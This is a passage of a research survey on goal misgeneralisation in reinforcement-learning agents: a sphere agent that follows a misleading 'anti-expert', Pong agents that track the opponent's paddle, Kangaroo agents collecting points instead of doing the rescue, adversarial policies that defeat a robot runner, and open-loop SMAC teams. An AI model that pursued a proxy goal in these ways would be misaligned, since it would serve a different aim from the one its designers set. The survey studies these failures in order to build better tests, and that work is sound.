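| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
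| Black cross, then red ring | 1 | 4 | 4 |

After training on the red cross alone, the agent would value a blue cross at 4 and a red ring at 1. It would reach the blue cross first in about 95% of the episodes in which it reached either. Next, it trains on the red ring, which already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training can add only 4 more points, and some of them go to the color red, so the ring shape ends up at 3.2. If the first goal had been a black cross, the ring shape would have reached 4.

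The cross's value stays at 4 in every row because training on a ring does not change it. With the history in the second row, the agent would choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 69% of the time, even though its latest goal was a ring. A tester who considered only the latest goal would suspect the wrong cue.

The full method fitted the data better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents trained on a single goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences between agents.

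The method can suggest which features to test, but its numbers may not carry over to other tasks. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent from a single random start. Their agents mostly followed shape, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents followed colour. The two studies used different objects, and which feature an agent follows may depend on how easy each shape and colour is to recognise. Researchers will therefore have to test their own agents to find out which feature they follow.

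### When a guide leads the wrong way

A co-player can also be a decoy. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to learn from a demonstrator within a single episode. The agent was the only learner, and the other players were scripted. It moves through a three-dimensional world with uneven ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres, which it has to visit in a secret cyclic order that changes each episode. The first sphere it enters always earns 1 point. After that, it gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each incorrect one.

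The agent can discover the order by trial and error, but a random guess is right only one time in twelve, because five spheres allow 24 possible cycles and only the secret one and its reverse are correct. In training, an expert bot that knew the order visited the spheres correctly, and the agent could avoid most of the penalties by following it.

The researchers wanted the agent to remember what the bot had shown it, so they used expert dropout, making the bot disappear and reappear at random during training episodes. They also added an auxiliary loss, a training signal separate from the reward. The agent's network had to predict where the bot was relative to the agent, and the loss penalised the distance between the prediction and the true position. This encouraged the network to keep track of the bot without directly rewarding the agent for following it. Agents trained without this loss,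 without the bot or without memory failed to solve even part of the task.

To measure how much an agent gained from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues defined a cultural transmission score:

$$CT = \frac{F + H - 2N}{2E}$$

$E$ is the expert's score. $F$, $H$ and $N$ are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, leaves halfway through or never appears, respectively. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets about 0.75. One that follows and remembers gets about 1, and one that doesn't need the expert gets about 0.

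In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by its own experiments. The researchers trained the main agent with an automatic procedure that adjusted task difficulty to keep the score between 0.75 and 0.85. This agent learned to follow and remember in many worlds, but its training kept it dependent on the expert. With a score of at least 0.75, an agent that never earns more points than the expert can earn at most a quarter of the expert's points when alone.

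The researchers also checked that the agent was using the bot's route. They had the bot demonstrate either the secret cycle or its reverse, which earn the same reward. In 1,000 trials, every full cycle the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown. An agent that merely performed better with the bot present would have had no reason to match its direction.

Shah and colleagues then tested the same agent with unfamiliar partners, including a random bot and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. They kept the partner present throughout the episode and ran each pairing in 100 worlds with obstacles and five spheres. The worlds measured 32 by 32 metres, which Bhoopchand and colleagues say is larger than any used in training, so Shah and colleagues needed the pairing with the ordinary expert as a control. The agent typically visited the spheres correctly at the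 first attempt when paired with the expert, but it kept following the anti-expert too and scored "far worse than a random policy".

The scoring rules explain how a skilful agent can do worse than a random one. According to Shah and colleagues, an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1. An agent that follows the anti-expert loses more points if it is better at navigating and keeping up. If it follows the anti-expert through ten spheres, it earns 1 point for the first and loses 1 point for each of the other nine, so it finishes with −8.

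Unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Bhoopchand and colleagues had tested the agent with experts whose movements contained random noise, which it had never met in training. It could learn and remember the correct route with up to about 30% noise, and could succeed by following the expert with 50%. It also learned from recordings of a human player, who moved quite differently from the bot. The agent could therefore cope with partners that moved in unfamiliar ways, as long as they broadly led it the right way.

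### Why didn't the penalties stop it?

The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it could detect that it was losing points. Ideally, it would have followed the anti-expert to the first incorrect sphere, noticed the penalty and begun to explore. But the agent was no longer learning during the test, so the penalties could affect its behaviour only if training had already taught it to respond to them by abandoning its partner.

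Training gave the agent little reason to learn when to stop following its partner. The experts it met were nearly perfect, so "follow the partner" and "follow the partner unless the penalties mount up" would have earned almost the same reward. If the agent entered an incorrect sphere while the expert was present, the mistake was probably its own, and following more closely was a good remedy. Bhoopchand and colleagues likewise call the failure unsurprising because the agent had encountered only near-perfect experts.

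The agent may also have followed the bot because it had no better strategy, since it failed to solve the task in an episode without any bot. That makes it harder to call the failure goal misgeneralisation, because Shah and colleagues' first condition is that the agent can do the intended task. They don't report testing whether the sphere agent could do it after a little extra training.

Bhoopchand and colleagues' plots of individual episodes offer better evidence on this point:

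| What the bot did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Never appeared | Failed to solve the task |
| Showed a correct route, then left | Continued on the correct route |
| Showed an incorrect route, then left | Continued on the incorrect route |
| Showed a correct route for 900 steps, then switched to an incorrect one | Switched to the incorrect route |

The second and fourth rows are the strongest evidence of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent knew how to do the task but pursued something else. After a correct demonstration, it could continue correctly on its own. When the bot stayed and went wrong, however, the agent followed it instead of using what it had learned. The plots show one episode for each condition, so they don't show how often this happens, but separate tests confirmed that the agent could usually remember a correct route after the bot left.

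Nobody set up the sphere agent's training to cause this failure. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) point out that it came from earlier work with a different purpose. In the maze tests, by contrast, the researchers deliberately fixed the goal's position or left its defining feature ambiguous. The sphere agent shows that the problem can arise in ordinary research, though a single case can't show how common it is.

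To prevent the failure, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a wider range of partners, including noisy experts and experts that pursue different objectives. They expect an agent would then learn which partners to follow and when to explore by itself, but they did not test this.

### Does the agent remember a path or an order?

When the agent carries on after the bot has left, it could be remembering either a path through the world or the order of the spheres, such as "red, blue, yellow, green". Both memories produce the same behaviour as long as the spheres stay where they are.

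Bhoopchand and colleagues propose moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping their order the same. This would show what the agent had learned from the demonstration. An agent that remembers the order should go to the spheres in their new places, while one that remembers the path should walk to the old places, which are now empty.

The agent's route would be more informative than its score. Visiting the old places in the demonstrated order would suggest that the agent was following a remembered path, whereas wandering might mean only that the change had confused it. As a matched shift, the testers could move the obstacles and leave the spheres where they were.

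### Using a misleading guide in a team

The sphere task is convenient for testing because each player earns its own reward, so an agent can still score well by leaving a partner that goes the wrong way. In a cooperative task, a misleading partner can make success impossible. For example, if testers on the five-by-five grid replaced A with a bot that walked to the wrong square and stayed there, the pair would score 0 whatever B did.

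One solution is to have the bot visit the wrong square first and then go to the goal in time for the pair to succeed. Testers would record whether B follows the bot to the wrong square or goes straight to the goal. They would also need a comparison in which the bot takes an equally unusual route that doesn't suggest a different goal. This test measures whether B relies on wrong information from its partner, whereas freezing or hiding the partner would remove information.

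### Decoys that are part of the game

In some games, the goal is to mislead another player. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a task called physical deception, in which two defenders guard two targets against one adversary. Only one target is real, and only the defenders know which. The adversary succeeds if it reaches the real target during the episode. The defenders succeed if they split up and cover both targets at once.

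If one defender stands at each target, their positions don't reveal which target is real. An adversary that heads for the false one may have made the best guess it could, so its error may be a success for the defenders and doesn't necessarily mean that it learned a spurious cue. In the sphere task, by contrast, the penalties gave the agent evidence that its partner was wrong.

An adversary in this game could still rely on a spurious cue. For example, it might train against defenders that always reach the real target just before the false one, and learn to go wherever a defender arrives first. That rule is sensible against those defenders, but not if the designer wants an adversary that can beat any defenders.

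To test whether the adversary relies on the defenders' habit, researchers could use defenders that reach the false target first. They would also need to give the adversary another way to identify the real target, such as a coloured mark that was equally reliable in training. If the adversary still followed the first defender, it would be relying on the habit over the mark. Without the mark, the adversary could not reliably find the real target, and its failure would show only that the defenders had deceived it.

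## What happens when another player is frozen, hidden or replaced?

An agent that relies on another player's movements often plays much worse when that player stops moving, disappears or is replaced by an unfamiliar one. In Pong, an agent that had been winning by about 21 points to 5 lost by about 21 to 8 when its opponent stood still for part of each rally. But an agent can also play better when it can't see the other player. In a contest between simulated robots, one robot lost most of its games to an unusual opponent, but won nearly all its games against that opponent once it could no longer observe it.

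### Following the paddle instead of the ball

In Pong, a learning agent plays against a scripted opponent. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The script makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the two are nearly always level.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* measured how closely the height of the opponent's paddle matches the height of the ball. The researchers had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well the two heights fit a straight line, was 99.6%. The Kendall correlation, which compares the order of the heights in pairs of frames, was 96.4%. Ignoring ties, the frame with the higher ball also had the higher paddle in about 98% of pairs.

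The researchers discovered the reliance on this link using SCoBots, which are agents that people can inspect. A SCoBot receives a list of objects instead of an image, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no tests. In Pong, the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the height of the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

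### Hiding and freezing the opponent

Two altered versions of the game tested whether the agents were doing what the tree suggested. In the "hidden enemy" version, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stays visible but, after returning the ball, stands still until the agent has hit it back.

In ordinary Pong, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 and agents that learned from images averaged 16.4. When the opponent was hidden, both kinds fell to the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the ordinary game.

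Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) reported scores for the lazy enemy in *HackAtari*, a collection of altered Atari games. They trained image-based agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| Agent trained with the lazy enemy | – | 18.1 |
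| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

The second row shows that an agent can win easily against the lazy enemy, so the fall to −12.6 does not mean the game had become too hard. The human scores hardly changed, which supports this conclusion, but they are weaker evidence because each average may come from as few as three people, and they lost heavily in both versions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* measures such drops relative to random play, which may also score differently after a change:

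$$PC = \frac{A_{\text{mod}} - A_{\text{org}}}{|A_{\text{org}}|}$$

$PC$ is the performance change, and $A$ is the player's advantage, meaning its score minus the score of random play in the same version of the game, modified or original. If random play scores −20.7 in ordinary Pong, the agent's advantage was 36.7 points in the ordinary game and 7.5 with the lazy enemy, a performance change of about −80%. The people's performance change was about +13%. These percentages are approximate because the figures come from two papers with slightly different set-ups.

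The lazy enemy reduced the agent's performance less than the hidden one did, perhaps because a frozen paddle, unlike a hidden one, still shows the height at which the ball set off. A flat shot arrives at roughly the same height, so an agent that follows the paddle could return flat shots and miss steep ones.

The two tests also have different weaknesses. Hiding the opponent removes an object from the screen, which could confuse an agent even if it didn't use the opponent to locate the ball. The lazy version keeps every object in view, and only the combination of positions is unusual. Since the agents did badly in both tests, a reaction to a missing object is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

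The SCoBots paper then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong by hitting steep shots that the opponent found hard to reach, so agents can play the game well without observing the opponent. Hiding the opponent could not affect these agents, since they never observed it, so their score in the ordinary game is the more informative result. A second remedy was to leave the opponent in view and give the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either.

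### Why importance maps missed the problem

An importance map marks the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's choice. For the image-based Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked reassuring, because a good player has to track all three to return the ball and get it past the opponent.

But a map shows only that an object matters, not what the agent uses it for. Suppose an agent aims its paddle at the height

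$$y = w\,b + (1 - w)\,e$$

where $b$ is the height of the ball, $e$ is the height of the opponent's paddle, and $w$ is the weight the agent puts on the ball. In training, $b$ and $e$ are almost equal, so $y$ is close to the height of the ball whatever the value of $w$. The rewards therefore give the agent little reason to prefer one weight to another.

If the opponent freezes and the ball ends up 40 pixels above or below the height of the opponent's paddle, the agent's aim is off by $40(1 - w)$ pixels. A Pong paddle is 16 pixels tall, so if we ignore the ball's size, the agent can be off by at most 8 pixels and still hit the ball.

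| Weight on the ball | Objects the map highlights | Error with the frozen opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Own paddle and ball | 0 pixels | Returns the ball |
| 0.9 | Both paddles and ball | 4 pixels | Returns the ball |
| 0.7 | Both paddles and ball | 12 pixels | Misses |
| 0.3 | Both paddles and ball | 28 pixels | Misses |

The agents in the second and third rows would have similar maps, with the ball brighter than the opponent's paddle in both, yet only one of them can play against the lazy enemy. The weights here are made up, and real networks don't take a simple weighted average, but the same difficulty applies to them. When two objects nearly always move together, a map made from ordinary play can't show what would happen if they separated.

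### Are easier games better tests?

An agent may score lower on a changed game simply because the game has become harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tries to rule this out by using altered games that people play at least as well as the originals. It tested agents on 17 Atari games and about 30 altered versions. Each game had one learning agent and usually some scripted players. Every type of agent did worse overall on the altered versions. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, twenty times as many as those in the 2024 lazy-enemy experiment, so long training does not prevent such drops.

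More than 120 people also took part, each playing one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. On average, people improved in 13 games, got slightly worse in one, and got clearly worse only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. But even the strongest image-based agents, trained with a method called IMPALA, lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games, though they stayed above expert human level on average across the altered versions. SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall, so working with a list of objects seems to help but does not solve the problem.

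A game that is easier for people can still be a poor test for a spurious cue. In Kangaroo, which has one learner and scripted players, a mother kangaroo climbs past monkeys to rescue her child. Delfosse and colleagues made the climb safe by removing the monkeys and the falling coconuts.

| Player | Ordinary Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the ordinary game | 1,838 | 0 |
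| Agent trained without monkeys or coconuts | – | 0 |
| People | 2,344 | 12,200 |

An agent trained on the easier version also scored 0, so the drop to 0 is less dramatic than it looks beside the one in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never learned to reach the end of the level, because they had not received a reward for it in training. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and collect points for punching monkeys instead, so removing the monkeys took away their source of points.

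The agents therefore fail the first condition for goal misgeneralisation, which is that they can do the intended task. It is also debatable whether punching monkeys was a mistake, since the game awarded points for it, even though the manual gives the rescue as the goal. Pong is much better evidence of reliance on a cue because its points match the intended goal, and retraining shows that the agent could have learned to win.

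### Can a causal model tell the ball from the paddle?

In principle, an agent that knew the rules of Pong could work out that the ball moves the opponent's paddle and not the other way round. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, tried to recover such rules automatically. A causal world model describes which parts of an environment change which others. Their tool, COMET, builds one in three steps:

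1. It finds the places in the game's memory that store the position of each object.
2. It searches for short formulas that predict how these stored values change from one step to the next.
3. It asks a language model to label the values, for example as "vertical speed of the ball".

For Pong, COMET used about 8,000 steps of a game played by a person. It correctly found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds, but it also equated the speed of the opponent's paddle with the ball's vertical speed, because the two matched in the vast majority of steps. The true rule, that the paddle moves towards the ball, is more complicated, and the search favours simple formulas. Both COMET and the agents made much the same mistake because ordinary play rarely separates the ball from the paddle.

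Dillies and colleagues suggest having COMET change the ball's speed and check how the opponent responds. A sharper test would put the ball above the paddle but moving down, because the paddle would then go up under the true rule but down under COMET's formula. The researchers altered the game's memory by hand to check their results, but had not yet built such interventions into COMET. They also report no scores for agents trained with the model, so it is unknown whether the model would stop agents from relying on the paddle.

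### Choosing modifications in JAXtari

The original Atari games are awkward to intervene in because researchers don't have the source code and have to edit a game's memory as it runs. In Pong, two places in memory hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting one of them has no effect because the game restores it at the next step, much as the enemies in Amidar jumped back to their paths after being moved.

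*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Its ready-made changes for Pong include the lazy enemy but not the hidden one, though users can write their own, including ones that hide things. Four of the ready-made changes are particularly relevant to the paddle cue, and the last column of this table lists how a tester could use each one.

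| Change | Effect | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy enemy | Opponent stands still until the agent returns the ball | Breaks the link while the ball approaches the agent |
| Random enemy | Opponent moves at random | Breaks the link throughout, but also makes the opponent weaker |
| Shifted enemy | Opponent's paddle moves sideways | Matched shift, because the paddle still tracks the height of the ball |
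| Shifted player | Agent's own paddle moves sideways | Second matched shift, but it also changes the timing of shots |

If an agent copes with the shifted enemy but fails against the lazy one, an unfamiliar screen is unlikely to be the cause of the failure. The random enemy should be easier to beat, so an agent that follows the ball should score at least as well as before.

The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games (one learner, often with scripted players) and then altered the games. Most changes lowered the agents' scores. But the researchers warn that a lower score doesn't always mean that the agent relied on a shortcut, because some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best way to play. For example, one Pong change gives extra reward for speeding up the ball, which an agent trained without that reward has no reason to do.

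Researchers have to train new agents for JAXtari, because small differences between it and the original Atari games may disrupt the play of agents trained on the originals. Training is now fairly quick, with PPO completing 100 million steps from images in under an hour on a single graphics processor. This makes it practical to train several agents on each altered game to find out whether the game is still winnable.

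### When not seeing an opponent helps

SCoBots trained without the opponent in view performed no worse in ordinary Pong. In other games, an opponent's position matters, so agents have good reason to use it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that such an input can still become a weakness.

The experiments used simulated robots that had learned by playing against each other. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, one robot tries to run across a finish line while the other tries to stop it. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new opponent, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned to lie on the ground in strange positions instead of standing in the way, and the runner usually failed to reach the line.

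To find out why, the researchers masked the opponent's position in the runner's observations. They replaced it with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, so the opponent appeared never to move.

| Opponent | Games it won against the normal runner | Games it won against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

The masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, even though the adversary could still physically block it. Masking would not have helped if the adversary had been winning by blocking the runner, so it had been winning because of how the runner reacted to what it observed.

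Against the normal opponent, the runner lost far more often when it had no information about the opponent, presumably because it could not avoid a robot that was trying to block it. Its opponents in training had tried to block it in ordinary ways, so it learned responses that worked for the positions they took up. Nothing in training had corrected its response to a robot lying on the ground in a strange position, so it moved badly when it saw one.

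The table also shows how rare unusual opponents would have to be for the input to remain worth having. Observing a normal opponent reduces the runner's losses by 31 percentage points, and observing the adversary increases them by about 85. If a fraction $p$ of opponents are adversaries, observing them is better on average as long as

$$31(1 - p) > 85p$$

which holds when $p$ is below about 27%. There were no such adversaries in the runner's training, so learning to use the input was clearly the better choice.

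The opponent's position therefore affects how the runner should act, so it isn't a spurious cue in the same sense as the paddle in Pong. The runner's response to it failed to generalise. The sphere-following agent had a similar weakness, since following a partner worked until the partner was the anti-expert. Removing the input would be a poor remedy, because the runner would then lose most of its games against normal opponents. Training against a wider range of opponents would be more promising, though the runner might still be vulnerable to behaviour that none of them showed.

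The experiment also shows why it helps to test with two kinds of opponent. Masking would have suggested that the runner used the information well if researchers had tested only the normal opponent, and that the information was useless if they had tested only the adversary. However, win rates don't show which of the runner's movements changed. Researchers studying simulated football have examined changes in behaviour more directly by comparing action probabilities.

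### Replacing a partner in a chase

In a predator-prey game, a team of predators learns to catch a prey that is learning to escape. The predators can pick up cues from each other as well as from the prey. For example, one predator may learn to wait in the east because its partner always drives the prey that way.

Freezing the partner would remove its help along with the cue, so a lower score would be hard to interpret. Testers can instead replace the partner with a predator from another training run, which is skilled but has different habits. They can then compare the result with a partner that moves at random. Suppose the team plays 100 episodes with each partner, with these invented results:

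| Partner | Episodes with a catch |
|---|---|
| Original partner | 80 |
| Predator from another run | 45 |
| Random mover | 30 |

The team loses 50 catches when the partner moves at random, and 35 when the partner is replaced by a skilled stranger, a predator trained separately. Most of the original partner's contribution therefore depended on the two predators having learned together. If the team had made 75 catches with the skilled stranger, it would have needed a competent partner but not a particular one. A result of 20 would mean that the stranger was a worse partner than one moving at random, perhaps because the two predators kept colliding.

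This interpretation assumes that the stranger is as skilled as the original partner. Testers can check this by measuring how well the stranger does with its own team. They should also swap predators between many pairs of runs, since any two runs may happen to produce similar habits.

A simple game also lets researchers use tabular agents, which store a separate value for every action in every situation. They can then count how often a new partner leads the agent into situations it never met in training. In those situations the table still has its starting values, so a bad move shows a lack of experience. A bad move in a familiar situation is better evidence that the agent is acting on its old partner's habits.

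### Replacing the prey or changing the predators' abilities

Replacing the prey raises another problem, because a new prey may also be better or worse at escaping. Testers can deal with this by matching predators and prey from two training runs in every combination. Here are some invented results, again out of 100 episodes:

| | Prey from run 1 | Prey from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predators from run 1 | 80 | 30 |
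| Predators from run 2 | 40 | 70 |

The first team makes 50 fewer catches against the unfamiliar prey, and the second team makes 30 fewer. On average, unfamiliarity costs 40 catches:

$$\frac{(80 - 30) + (70 - 40)}{2} = 40$$

The first team's loss is larger because the prey from run 2 is harder to catch. A tester who looked only at that team would wrongly attribute the whole loss of 50 to unfamiliarity. The average of 40 still combines two effects. The predators may have learned the habits of their own prey, and the prey may have learned to avoid predators with some habits but not others. Replacing the learned prey with a scripted one that escapes in a new way would test the predators alone.

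Testers can also change an agent's abilities, for instance by making one predator slower. A slow predator will catch less even if it makes the best possible choices, so the fair comparison is with a team that trained with the slow predator. Suppose the original team makes 80 catches at normal speed and 35 when one predator is slow, while the team trained with the slow predator makes 60. About 20 of the 45 lost catches are due to the lower speed, and the other 25 are due to the original team playing as if all its members were still fast.

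## Can a team succeed without looking at the situation?

A team can earn full reward without observing anything if every episode starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same results. The agents only have to memorise a list of moves. An open-loop policy works this way, choosing each action from the time step alone. If several agents share one network, it also needs each agent's number to select that agent's moves. A closed-loop policy also uses observations.

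### Why a fixed list of moves can be optimal

Suppose every episode starts in state $s_0$, transitions are deterministic and an episode lasts $T$ steps.

1. Write down any list $\mathbf{a}$ that gives every agent an action for each of the $T$ steps. The start and the list together determine every later state, and therefore the total reward $G(s_0, \mathbf{a})$.
2. Now take any closed-loop team policy $\pi$, even the best one. In each episode it produces some list of actions, so its average reward is a weighted average of the rewards of those lists:

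$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} P_\pi(\mathbf{a})\, G(s_0, \mathbf{a})$$

3. An average can't be larger than its largest term, so at least one list earns $V(\pi)$ or more.
4. Give each agent its own part of that list. The agents can now do as well as $\pi$ by counting time steps.

The argument breaks down when the start varies. If state $s$ occurs with probability $b_0(s)$, one list has to serve every start, and

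$$\max_{\mathbf{a}} \sum_s b_0(s)\, G(s, \mathbf{a}) \;\le\; \sum_s b_0(s) \max_{\mathbf{a}} G(s, \mathbf{a})$$

The right-hand side is the best possible reward for agents that know where they started. The difference between the two sides is the most this knowledge can add to the reward.

### Four moves that work from one start

On the five-by-five grid, suppose A always starts in the middle of the west edge, B in the middle of the east edge, and the goal is in the middle of the north edge. The following list takes both agents to the goal, where they stay.

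| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | east | north |
| 2 | east | north |
| 3 | north | west |
| 4 | north | west |

If B starts one square away and repeats its list, the result depends on the direction of the shift.

| B starts | B ends | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| On its usual square | On the goal | 1 |
| One square south | Directly south of the goal | 0 |
| One square west | Directly west of the goal | 0 |
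| One square north | On the goal | 1 |

An agent that observed the grid would easily reach the goal from any of these squares within ten steps. The open-loop B succeeds from the northern square only because the wall blocks its second move north. A tester who tried only that start would miss the problem, so the choice of starting states matters, whether testers write them by hand or search for them.

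### Taking away observations in StarCraft

The proof shows that a good list exists, but training may not find it. *SMACv2* tested this by training open-loop and closed-loop teams on the original SMAC, where several learners fight a scripted enemy. It used MAPPO and another standard algorithm, QMIX. Both kinds of team received the time step, but only the closed-loop teams received the usual observations. Open-loop QMIX ran only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

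The study reports win rates as learning curves averaged over three training runs. For comparison, the last column below gives the win rates of ordinary MAPPO teams in *MAGIC* (2026), a later study that used some of the same maps. The map names give the number of units, so 5m_vs_6m is five marines against six.

| Map | Open-loop result | Ordinary MAPPO, later study |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | MAPPO did as well as with observations | – |
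| 3s5z | MAPPO did as well as with observations | 94.1% |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | High win rates, but far below closed-loop teams | – |
| MMM2 | QMIX did well | 81.4% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well | – |
| 5m_vs_6m | No good policy | 90.5% |
| 6h_vs_8z | No good policy | 71.2% |
| corridor | No good policy | 54.8% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No good policy | – |

Open-loop teams therefore failed to learn well on only four maps. Difficulty alone doesn't explain those failures, because ordinary teams win about 90% of battles on 5m_vs_6m, one of the four. The failures also don't prove that no good open-loop policy exists, because on 2c_vs_64zg one algorithm found a good one while the other learned nothing.

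Each agent in the open-loop teams received the current time step and a list of its legal actions. Attacking an enemy is legal only when that enemy is in range, so an agent that strongly prefers attacking can move until an attack becomes legal, which is a simple reaction to the enemy's position. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from memorised moves, so it probably overstates how well a team could do from the time step alone.

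The success of open-loop teams shows that ordinary SMAC teams could ignore their observations on many maps without losing much reward, but it doesn't prove that they do. The researchers came closer to testing ordinary teams by training a new network to predict the values that a trained QMIX team assigned to its actions. Even with all unit features hidden, the network could predict these values from the time step with an error of about 5–10% of the average value for most of the episode.

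This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the value is an estimate of the reward still to come, which tends to change steadily during a battle. The time step could predict the value well even if the best action at each moment depended on where the enemies were.

### How SMACv2 changes the battle

SMACv2 makes memorised lists much less useful by creating a new battle for every episode. It draws each unit from three types, two with a probability of 45% each and one with 10%. The rare type is a special unit, such as the medivac, which heals allies but can't attack. Both sides get the same mix of types, apart from the extra enemies on some maps.

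The starting positions also vary. In "reflect" battles, the allies start at random places on one side of the map and the enemies start at the mirror-image places. In "surround" battles, the allies start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. The benchmark also gives each unit type its own sight and attack ranges, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all types.

Open-loop teams could not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, even where ordinary teams did well. Ordinary teams usually did worse on SMACv2 than on SMAC, too. In *MAGIC*, for example, MAPPO won 94.1% of its battles on SMAC's 3s5z map but 47.5% on a SMACv2 map with five units a side. The best of the six methods in that study won 97.8% and 66.5%, respectively.

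SMACv2 tested its changes by removing them one at a time on the five-unit maps. Without random starts, MAPPO won close to 100% of battles. Reducing the variety of units also made the battles easier, while the new ranges had little effect. Random starts were clearly a large part of the challenge, but these results don't show that teams went back to memorising moves when the starts were fixed, because they may just have had fewer situations to learn.

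SMACv2 discourages teams from memorising moves during training, but it is not a cue-breaking test by itself because its training and test episodes come from the same distribution. To find out whether a team trained on SMAC has memorised its moves, researchers would have to test that team from different starts.

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) made it easier to compare fixed and varied starts. Its MessySMAC benchmark keeps the original maps but has the agents take a set number of random steps before each episode begins. It also reverses the sign of some measurements in the observations. Win rates fell for every method compared as the number of random steps grew. Part of the fall may be because the enemy can ambush the agents during those steps, which makes the battles harder.

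### How researchers use SMACv2 now

By 2026, researchers often use SMACv2 alongside the original SMAC. *QSIM* (2026) tests a learning method on eight SMAC maps and two of SMACv2's three races. *HiComm* (2026) tests a method of communication between agents on SMACv2. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports the two benchmarks separately and presents its SMACv2 results, which came from short training runs, as evidence of a limitation of its method.

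*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that win rate and reward can also diverge on SMACv2. It treats reward as the better measure for judging algorithms because they are trained to maximise it. If the intended goal is to win the battle, win rate is more relevant to a tester, and a gap between the two is worth investigating.

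### How agents settle on a convention

Agents can ignore their observations even in a task designed to make them pay attention to each other. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) created such a task, a Prediction Game for four learning agents, in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. The Markov property means that the current state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. An agent that observes only part of the state may have to infer the rest from memory and from its knowledge of the other agents.

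At each step of the game, every agent observes the previous actions of its two neighbours, chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. The agents share a reward for correct predictions. They could earn it by observing each other, but they could also settle on a convention, such as always choosing the same action, which would make prediction easy without any observations.

Tessera and colleagues compared ordinary agents with "blind" ones that received no observations, not even the time step. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with scripted partners. Each partner cycled through actions from a random starting point, repeating each action for a few steps.

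| Learning agents | Score with original partners | Score with two scripted partners |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, network with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, network without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

With their original partners, the blind agents did almost as well as agents that could observe their neighbours. After the partners were replaced, the agents that could observe their neighbours had no clear advantage, which suggests that they had not learned to use what they observed.

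The researchers then trained new agents with the scripted partners from the beginning. Agents with memory learned to predict the cycles, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. So the networks could use observations and memory, but the first version of the game didn't require them to. Tessera and colleagues attribute this more to the design of the task than to the learning algorithm.

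### Measuring dependence on observations

To measure how closely actions depended on observations, Tessera and colleagues used mutual information:

$$I(O;A) = \sum_{o,a} p(o,a) \log \frac{p(o,a)}{p(o)\,p(a)}$$

It is zero if the observation $o$ doesn't help predict the action $a$, and grows as the observation becomes more informative. They also calculated it for the network's memory. In the Prediction Game, both values were low for agents that had learned together and higher for agents that had trained with scripted partners.

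Mutual information between observations and actions can be high even when a policy ignores its observations. On the grid, the open-loop A moves east from its first two squares and north from the next two. Its square predicts its action perfectly, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common actions. The square and action are correlated because the time step determines both, and A would make the same moves if it couldn't see the grid.

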